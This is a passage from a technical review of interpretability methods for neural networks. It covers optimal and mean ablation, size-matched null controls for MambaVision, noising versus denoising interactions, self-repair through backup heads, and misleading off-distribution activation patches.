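For the best circuits, resampling does almost seven times as much damage as mean ablation on IOI, but less than twice as much on Greater-Than. Counterfactual patching does less damage than optimal ablation on Greater-Than. This is consistent with the proof, because counterfactual patching is a partial ablation. Li and Janson also stopped fitting the constants early for this comparison.

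The choice of ablation also affects how good the hand-made circuits, which researchers worked out by studying the two tasks in detail, look next to automatically found ones. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-made one on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, circuits with fewer connections than the hand-made ones had losses 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson argue that careful human analysis probably did find the important parts, so spoofing must have made the hand-made circuits look worse than they are. That may be right, but the gap could also be smaller under optimal ablation because the fitted constants make up for connections that the human analysts missed.

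### Results on factual recall

Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject of each prompt either with the usual Gaussian noise or by replacing its embeddings with a fitted constant. They measured what share of the right answer's lost probability returned when they restored clean activations. They fitted the constants on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. The right answer had an average probability of 30.6% on the intact test prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant did more damage, presumably because noise leaves part of the original embedding in place.

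| Restored activations (windows of five layers) | Probability recovered, noise | Probability recovered, constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last token, highest-scoring window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the last token, average of windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLP layers at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLP layers at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

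Most components seem to help a little when noise is used, whereas with the constant a few help a lot and most hardly at all. With the constant, restoring any one of attention layers 30, 32 and 34 at the last token recovers more than 8%, while earlier work with noise had to restore several layers together to see much effect.

The higher peak is partly a result of the method. Li and Janson fit a separate constant for each restored component, chosen to minimize the loss after restoration, which tends to raise the score. The low scores in the middle layers are more informative, because they stayed low despite the same fitting.

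Kevin Meng and colleagues singled out the MLP layers at the last subject token as an important site for recalling facts. The last two rows show that with noise, that position alone recovers more than half of what all the subject tokens recover together, but with the constant it recovers less than a third. The earlier subject tokens may therefore matter more than Meng and colleagues thought.

Li and Janson also used optimal constants to test how early a model has gathered the context it needs. In GPT-2 XL, they replaced the last-token output of every attention layer after a chosen point with a constant, so that no more information could arrive from earlier tokens. When the replacement started at about layer 35 or later, the loss relative to the model's normal prediction was below 0.01. The tuned lens, an existing method that trains a linear map to predict the final activation from an earlier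 one, did not reach a loss that low even at the last layer.

### Is optimal ablation the canonical measure?

Li and Janson call their method "in a certain sense, a canonical choice". It is the only total ablation that always answers their question, which is how well the model could have done on the task without the component. But they acknowledge that they have no entirely precise definition of importance and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure is correct. In the online exchange *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, one participant says that every clearly stated question has its own correct ablation, which would be zero ablation for someone who wants to reproduce a behaviour from scratch.

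Like the mean, the optimal constant can contain information that all the inputs in D share. Suppose every prompt in D names a French city and asks which country it is in. A constant that represents "France" can then perfectly replace a component that computes the country from the city, so the component's optimal gap is zero. This is correct by Li and Janson's definition, since they measure importance on a particular task. But a component with a low score may still be important on other inputs, and a different D or loss needs a new constant.

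A more serious worry is that fitting could create a behaviour instead of revealing one. Gradient descent looks for a value that lowers the loss, and that value might activate parts of the network that normally play no role in the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

Li and Janson used the random circuits in the earlier table to test whether constants alone could produce the behaviour. If they could, random circuits should do well under optimal ablation. Their loss on IOI was 2.723, which was lower than under any other ablation but far above the 0.176 of the best circuit found. Li and Janson fitted the constants on 200 batches of prompts instead of the usual 10,000, but report that longer fitting made little difference in a smaller sample of random circuits. The test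 rules out that constants can make almost any set of connections work, but they could still repair a circuit that is nearly right, which matters more in practice.

The optimal constant may also be off-distribution, since it need not be close to the component's average or even a value the component ever produces. Li and Janson limit this for attention heads by fitting the constant before the head's final matrix, so it can't write to parts of the residual stream that the head can't reach. Their main reply is that almost every intervention on a component is off-distribution, because the other neurons in its layer nearly determine its value. In their view, the useful test is whether the replacement misleads later layers. An ordinary value from the wrong input can do more harm than a strange value that later layers treat like the original.

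That reply is convincing about damage, but less so about explanation. A small gap shows that the output on this task stayed close to the original, but not that the network reached it in its usual way.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide an outside comparison in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Circuits found with counterfactual patching scored better than those found with mean or optimal ablation, which scored about the same as each other. This counts against a general advantage for optimal constants in finding circuits, but the benchmark favours counterfactual patching because it also replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt. Mueller and colleagues also fitted the constants separately from the search, whereas Li and Janson fit both together.

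The best constants also depend on which connections the circuit keeps, so a search that tests connections one at a time would have to refit them at every step. But optimal ablation needs no paired prompts. Li and Janson give the example of measuring the effect of "not" in "Paris is not a city in the country of". Removing the word shifts every later word, which makes it hard to patch between the two sentences. Optimal ablation avoids this problem because it can replace a component with the same constant at every position.

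### Comparing an ablation with a shuffled one

Optimal ablation compares one replacement with the best possible one. Another approach compares an ablation with a meaningless change of the same size in the same place. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) applied this second approach to MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention layers with Mamba layers. Mamba layers scan the patches of an image in sequence and keep a running state. Kousar and Zia call a layer of either kind a block.

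Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with its average x̄, which is the same as adding the perturbation x̄ − x. The size-matched null adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. For example, if a block outputs (1, 4, 2) and its average output is (4, 4, 1), the perturbation is (3, 0, −1). Shuffling its three entries, or channels, might give (−1, 3, 0), which changes the output to (0, 7, 2) instead of the average. The two perturbations have the same length and enter the network at the same point, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

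The content effect compares the two:

C = accuracy with the shuffled perturbation − accuracy with mean ablation

A positive C means mean ablation does more damage than a shuffled change of the same size. Kousar and Zia used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged each result over ten shuffles. For comparison, they tested two attention-only classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. In the table, damage and content effects are in percentage points of accuracy.

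| Model | Average damage per block | Content effect, average over blocks | Largest content effect, ignoring sign | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three MambaVision models, real and shuffled damage are nearly equal. The 90% interval for the average content effect runs from −0.044 to +0.016 points. Kousar and Zia decided before the main runs to treat any effect within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent to no effect. Mean ablation does the most damage at one block, where it causes a loss of 1.13 points and shuffling causes a loss of 1.29. This block would rank as the most important in the model in an ordinary ablation study,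 but a shuffled perturbation produces the same ranking.

The test can detect when content matters. In DeiT-Small's second layer, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 9.7 points and shuffling lowered it by 5.4, a content effect of 4.2 points. The largest positive content effect in Swin-T was 1.0 point.

Much of the contrast comes from how little damage MambaVision's blocks do singly. A block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore also report a content share, which scales the effects by the damage:

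content share = √(sum of C² over blocks / sum of damage² over blocks)

Subtracting an estimate of the sampling noise from the top sum puts MambaVision-T close to Swin-T, and only DeiT-Small stands out. The right conclusion is that removing one MambaVision block does little harm, not that its blocks carry unusually little content.

DeiT-Small's share of 0.91 is also easy to misread, because squaring the effects removes their signs. In its first layer, mean ablation causes a 1.4-point drop and shuffling a 10.1-point drop, so the content effect is −8.7. That layer accounts for about three quarters of the sum in the numerator. Without it, the content share is about 0.46, close to that of MambaVision-S.

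The first layer also shows that shuffling can itself do unusual damage, because it can put a large value into a channel whose values are usually small. Kousar and Zia checked for this in MambaVision-T with a second null that keeps every number in its channel and flips some of the signs at random. The average content effect was −0.005 points, so the close match doesn't depend on shuffling. The second null is a weaker test, however, because about half the channels keep their sign and are identical to those in the real ablation.

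Resampling gave almost the same ranking of the 12 blocks as mean ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.96. It did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none. This fits the earlier result for linear layers, because two random activations differ from each other by about √2 times as much as one differs from the mean.

The damage also depends on where the perturbation enters. Mean ablation of one attention block caused a drop of 0.58 points, compared with 0.08 for one Mamba block, although the perturbations were about the same size relative to the residual stream. MambaVision places its Mamba blocks before its attention blocks within each stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of block type from that of depth.

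### What a content effect measures

A content effect near zero doesn't prove that no information was lost. Mean ablation deletes what the block computed for this image, while shuffling leaves the block's output in place and adds a meaningless disturbance to it (spoofing), and the two can do equal damage. Similar rankings across blocks wouldn't settle the question either, because a block whose output varies more from image to image may carry more information and also produces a larger perturbation. The near-zero effect does show that the damage figure alone is no evidence about what a block computes.

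Kousar and Zia point out that the null matches the size and location of the perturbation but not its direction. If later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others, the effect of that sensitivity will be mistaken for an effect of content.

A mismatched reference distribution can hide a content effect. Kousar and Zia enlarged the images from 224 to 384 pixels and measured an average effect of +0.23 points when they used averages recomputed for the larger images. With the old averages, the effect was −0.005, because the mismatch added the same irrelevant error to both the real and the shuffled perturbations.

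Other studies use related controls. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares ablating a chosen set of sparse autoencoder features with ablating random features, which it adds one by one until they contribute about as much to the residual stream as the chosen set. This separates the effect of which features are removed from the effect of how much is removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares removing one direction in a layer's activations with removing 500 random directions. This shows whether the chosen direction is unusual, but a random direction may account for less of the activation, so a larger effect from the chosen direction could still come from a larger change.

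Kousar and Zia found clear content effects in MambaVision when they removed blocks in groups. Mean ablation of all six attention blocks in MambaVision-T caused a drop of 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the drops from ablating each block alone. Ablating all six Mamba blocks caused a drop of 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum. Real perturbations in different blocks can point the same way and add up. Shuffling each block's perturbation independently would lose this alignment and make the comparison unfair, so Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage. The shuffled perturbations caused drops of 7.8 points for the attention group and 1.8 for the Mamba group, leaving content effects of 12.8 and 2.1 points.

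## Why does a component's score depend on the state of the others?

The gap between joint and separate ablation can be even larger than in MambaVision. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found that in transformers trained on simple sequence tasks, ablating a group of redundant components together did 14 times the damage predicted from ablating them individually.

Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, while denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two methods measure different quantities because the rest of the network is in a different state in each. Denoising measures the component's pure effect, which reaches the output only through that component. Noising measures the pure effect plus an interaction with the rest of the network. Most researchers rank components by noising, so their scores include the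 interaction.

### The interaction formula

Let M be the component and B its bypass, meaning everything that reaches the later layers without passing through M. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it. Let Y(M, B) be the output, with 1 for a clean state and 0 for a corrupted one. Four runs then give three quantities:

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

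denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

In the simplest cases, M and B are single numbers, each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Output | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M × B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The larger of M and B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the output is M × B, corrupting M in the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, but restoring M in the corrupted run leaves it at 0 because B is still 0. If the output is the larger of M and B, corrupting M in the clean run changes nothing because B is still 1, but restoring M in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. A researcher who only corrupted M would call it essential in the first network and irrelevant in the second, and one who only restored M would conclude the opposite.

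Heimersheim and Nanda had described the same pattern with logic gates. The product behaves like an AND gate, which needs both inputs, and the larger value behaves like an OR gate, which needs only one. Chen, Yang and colleagues built a search method on this idea in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). They showed that noising can recover every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. A search that uses only noising therefore tends to leave out redundant parts of a circuit.

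The method searches for connections by both noising and denoising. It labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If noising returns many more, some additive connections will be mislabeled AND.

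### How large the interaction gets

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also give an upper limit on the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (distance M moves) × (distance B moves) × (maximum curvature)

The distances are between the clean and corrupted values. The curvature measures how sharply the output's response to the residual stream bends anywhere between the four runs. If the corrupted values in the M × B example are 0.5 instead of 0, M and B each move half as far. The four outputs are then 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the interaction falls from 1 to 0.25. The limit requires a smooth function, and the usual transformer operations are smooth. It doesn't cover the larger-of-two example, where the output has a kink, but the formula for the interaction still applies there.

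If the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero however far the activations move. This makes some test models misleadingly easy. Tracr compiles small programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to check circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component they patched. A method can therefore pass tests on these models even if it can't handle the interactions in a trained language model.

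In trained models, the two directions can rank attention heads very differently.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation between noising and denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
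| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The pattern fits the upper limit. Changing one word from singular to plural moves the activations only a little, so interactions can only be small. Substituting three unrelated names moves the activations much further, so interactions can be larger.

Choosing very similar prompts is only a partial remedy because it also narrows what the experiment can find. The IOI circuit has four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name. With swapped names, noising ranks none of them in the top 26, but with unrelated names, it ranks one of them second among all 144 heads. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so it is a poor test for heads that respond to repetition.

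### What each direction misses

The IOI circuit shows which heads each patching direction undervalues. The scores below are changes in logit difference, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
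| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising makes head 9.6, one of the three name movers that copy the right name to the output, look like one of the most harmful heads in the model. Denoising makes head 8.6, an S-inhibition head that steers attention away from the repeated name, look useless. Restoring a name mover's clean output probably helps almost regardless of the state of the other components, because that output already contains the right name. An S-inhibition head only redirects the attention of later heads, so restoring it probably does little when the corrupted prompt doesn't contain the right name for them to copy.

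The scores behind these averages also vary a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score was larger than its average.

### Self-repair

In the original IOI study, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. This is self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one.

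One suspected cause of self-repair in GPT-2 is dropout during training, which may have taught the network to cope with missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

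McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct and total effects across 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to the predicted token's logit, with all later layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which means later layers offset part of the loss rather than adding to it. This compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

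They describe two simple mechanisms that could hide a layer's effect. In the first, a backup contributes nothing while the original layer works and takes over when it fails. In the second, which they call erasure, a later layer subtracts whatever the original adds, and stops subtracting when the original is gone. If the compensation is complete, noising gives 0 in both cases, but denoising gives different results. In the backup case, restoring the original in a corrupted run has its full effect, because the backup has no clean information to supply. Under erasure, restoring it has no effect, because the later layer cancels it. The backup case therefore has the same negative interaction as the larger-of-two example, while erasure has none.

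Erasure is another kind of interaction between two components. Suppose one component adds 10 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 7. Ablating the first lowers the logit by 3. If the researcher has already ablated the second, ablating the first lowers the logit by 10.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence to single attention heads, ordinary training text and several families of models. They measured self-repair as

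self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens the compensation was larger than the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

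Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size, an operation called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division makes every remaining contribution larger than before. If the divisor shrinks by about 2%, a gap of 10 between two logits grows by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. They also found small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer that counteracted a head's output, and did so less once the head was ablated.

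Self-repair makes a low ablation score ambiguous, because the component may be unimportant or others may compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that repair is usually incomplete. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they often stand out even after losing much of their measured effect. Components near the cut-off for importance are more likely to be misclassified.

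### Finding a backup

A fully dormant backup escapes both directions of patching. Its clean activation contributes nothing, so corrupting it does no damage and restoring it brings no benefit. To find it, a researcher has to remove the component it stands in for. The relevant quantity is the cross-interaction of two components or groups:

cross-interaction = damage from ablating both − damage from ablating the first − damage from ablating the second

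A positive value means that each matters more once the other is gone, as with a backup. A negative value means that each matters less, as when one head relies on another's output. (These signs are the reverse of those for the interaction between M and its bypass. The cross-interaction of M and B is 1 for the larger-of-two example and −1 for M × B.)

By this test, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that only some of the eight documented backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers. After they ablated all three name movers, the noising score of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 rose from −0.36 to 0.24. The scores hardly changed for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which copy names much as the name movers do. These three heads have a negative interaction with the rest of the model, but that doesn't establish that they are backups, because a negative interaction would also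 appear if the output levelled off as more heads supported the same name.

A head's positive interaction with the model as a whole is just as ambiguous. S-inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect repetition, and all 36 pairs between these groups have negative cross-interactions. Negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, have positive cross-interactions with all four S-inhibition heads. But the heads that detect repetition and the negative name movers both have positive interactions with the whole model, so that single number per head can't distinguish the two relationships.

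*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to search for backup heads. The method ablates each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the size of the effect grows. A documented backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the model is damaged.

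They also checked that the backups do the repairing. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. *Copy Suppression* (2023), an earlier study of one attention head, divides up such a response by crediting each later component with its change in direct contribution, as a share of the total change.

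The evidence for the search is weaker beyond this circuit. Gong and colleagues compared its scores with measured repair in 12 tests covering four types of head. The scores and the measured repair agreed in direction in 11 tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to know which components to remove first.

Cross-interactions between large groups can be even stronger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads increase the logit difference while the circuit is intact, since corrupting them alone lowers it by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they shift the output towards the wrong name, and corrupting them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. A faithfulness score is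 measured with everything outside a circuit replaced at once, so it includes all the interactions among the replaced components.

### Zero and mean ablation

Zero and mean ablation insert a constant that doesn't come from any particular second prompt, so there is no paired corrupted run in which to restore the clean activation. For this reason, Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold that mean ablation defines neither a pure effect nor an interaction with the bypass. The same reasoning applies to zero ablation.

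Resample ablation has a second run for each draw, but if the second text is unrelated to the original, we would rarely learn anything useful about the original task by restoring one clean activation in that run.

Heimersheim and Nanda group zero and mean ablation with noising as tests of what breaks the behaviour, because all three replace an activation while the model processes the clean prompt. A component can therefore get a low score under any of them if it has a working backup among the other components.

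Cross-interactions carry over fully, since measuring them requires only runs with neither component ablated, each ablated alone, and both ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured them with mean ablation on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. With resampling, the excess was 0.194. The two methods agreed on the sign of the interaction for all six pairs among the first four MLP layers.

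The amount of self-repair can depend on the value that replaces a component's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Ablating the head reduced the LayerNorm divisor, and so amplified the remaining logits, on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. Differences between zero and mean ablation scores may therefore come partly from this rescaling.

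Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation. Gong and colleagues held the divisor fixed in their search for backup heads, and the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 94% to 98%. Rescaling had made other heads look a little like backups, but the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth without it.

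## When do unnatural activations give a misleading result?

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. An intervention can also make an unimportant component look important, by producing the answer a researcher predicted through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. In both cases, the replacement puts the network into an unusual state. Many unusual states don't invalidate the researcher's conclusion, but it is difficult to tell which ones do.

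### What counts as off-distribution

Suppose a component outputs two numbers, (4, 6) when the subject of a sentence is singular and (6, 4) when it is plural. In a sentence with a singular subject, a replacement can be off-distribution at three levels:

| Level | Example | What is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen value | (0, 0), from zero ablation | Neither number is ever 0 |
| Unseen combination | (6, 6), from swapping only the first number | Both numbers occur, but never together |
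| Mismatch with the rest of the run | (6, 4), from a plural sentence | The vector is natural, but other components are still processing a singular subject |

Mean ablation inserts (5, 5), which the component never outputs either, though 5 lies between two values that do occur. Miller and colleagues therefore consider mean and resample ablation closer to the model's usual activations than zero ablation or Gaussian noise.

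Resampling a whole component avoids unseen values and unseen combinations within that component. McGrath and colleagues point out that every resampled activation is one the network produced on another input, so it keeps features such as the extremely large values that a few coordinates often take. But resampling only part of an activation, or resampling several components from different inputs, can still create combinations that never occur.

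A resampled activation is natural on its own, but it may not match the other components' outputs, so later layers can still receive an unnatural input. Suppose a second component normally outputs the same two numbers as the first, and later layers read the sum. That sum is (8, 12) for singular subjects and (12, 8) for plural ones. Resampling the first component alone can give (6, 4) + (4, 6) = (10, 10), which the later layers never receive on an ordinary sentence.

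### Mixing two natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that combining parts of two natural activations will usually produce unnatural ones if a researcher tries enough pairs. In their simplest case, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one activation is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), both on the edge. A patch that takes the first number from one and the second number from the other gives (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

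√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is the worst case, about 41% further out than any natural activation. If the two points are drawn uniformly from the disc, only about 9% of such patches land outside it. But if the natural activations lie only on the circle itself, almost every patch lands off it, either outside or inside.

The general proof shows that a set of activations is safe from this problem only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

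The proof applies when a researcher replaces only some of the numbers in an activation, for example a few neurons in a layer. It doesn't apply inside a component whose whole activation comes from another run. But replacing one component mixes values from two runs in the combined list of all the components' activations, so the same argument explains the mismatch in the singular and plural example.

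Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two conditions. They tested it in 100 contexts at four token positions.
- Sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. They compared 2,000 copies with natural activations.
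- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn which directions in an activation to swap between inputs so that the output changes as predicted. They tested 1,000 patched activations from a version called Boundless DAS.

Grant and colleagues mainly measured the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points in one cloud must travel to turn it into another. For all three methods, patched activations were farther from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Even mean-difference patching, which only adds a fixed vector, produced a visible shift. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because a shift may not affect the computation.

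### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless when the later network ignores it. If the next layer reads only the sum of a component's two numbers, then (4, 6), (6, 4) and (5, 5) all give 10. More generally, a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W ignores any vector v for which Wv = 0, since

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Such vectors form the null space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything after the patched layer, so a change also counts as harmless if it alters later activations but not the final output. For instance, if a later layer uses only the sign of a number, changing 3 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never occurs with the other values present.

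Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Replacing (4, 6) with (5, 5) doesn't affect a claim about the sum, but it would mislead someone studying how much each number contributes.

Pernicious divergence activates a pathway that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that reads four numbers, a to d, through three units. Each unit outputs 0 if its total is negative:

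unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
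| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the classification to A. The first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, while the second works through unit 1, which some real class A inputs also activate. A researcher who looked only at the output would take both as confirmation that the added vector represents class A.

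Grant and colleagues note that the first patch no longer changes the class when the patched activation is moved to the nearest point between the natural class A activations. They take this to confirm that divergence caused the effect. But that nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A, and it scores 0, although every real class A input scores above 0. The second patch projects to the same point and also stops changing the class, even though it worked through an ordinary unit. In this network, averaging natural activations produces an unnatural activation that affects the score, so mean ablation could also mislead.

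A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can push the output towards a third class, C. No natural input gives class C when the signal is below 1. After the first patch, the output is class A while the signal is below 0.75 and class C once it rises above that. A test that used only signals below 0.75 would miss the switch to class C.

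### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a specific form of pernicious divergence. It occurs in subspace patching, which replaces an activation's position along one or more chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. For a single direction v of length 1,

patched activation = h + (p′ − p) × v

where p and p′ are the positions of the original activation h and the second activation along v.

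Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third passes x to the output.

Suppose x is 1 and a researcher patches from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have located the signal in two units that play no part in carrying it. The variation in the first unit, which is disconnected, determined the size of the change, and the second unit, which is normally dormant, passed the change to the output. Replacing both units completely would give (5, 0, 1) and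 leave the output at 1, so patching whole units avoids the illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to find two directions that carry the position of the repeated name, one in the hidden activations of MLP layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often it changed the preferred name.

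| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: all hidden activations | −8% | 0% |
| MLP layer: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP layer: only the part of that direction that affects the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

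Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of that direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, most of the effect disappeared. The matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least three quarters of the input dimensions are disconnected from the layer's output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the corresponding test.

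They expect similar directions in any unused MLP layer that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, they also found directions that changed a recalled fact, such as a landmark's city, in layers where patching the whole activation had a negligible effect. They recommend running methods such as DAS on the residual stream, where a signal can't bypass the patch at that position, and checking the result by other means.

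Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They make several objections:

- Natural activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that represents something real will often include an ignored part.
- The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions, which they count as a failure to find anything. In their own experiments, the best residual-stream direction changed about 70%.
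- The share of logit difference removed can mislead. A shift in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the difference without changing the prediction.
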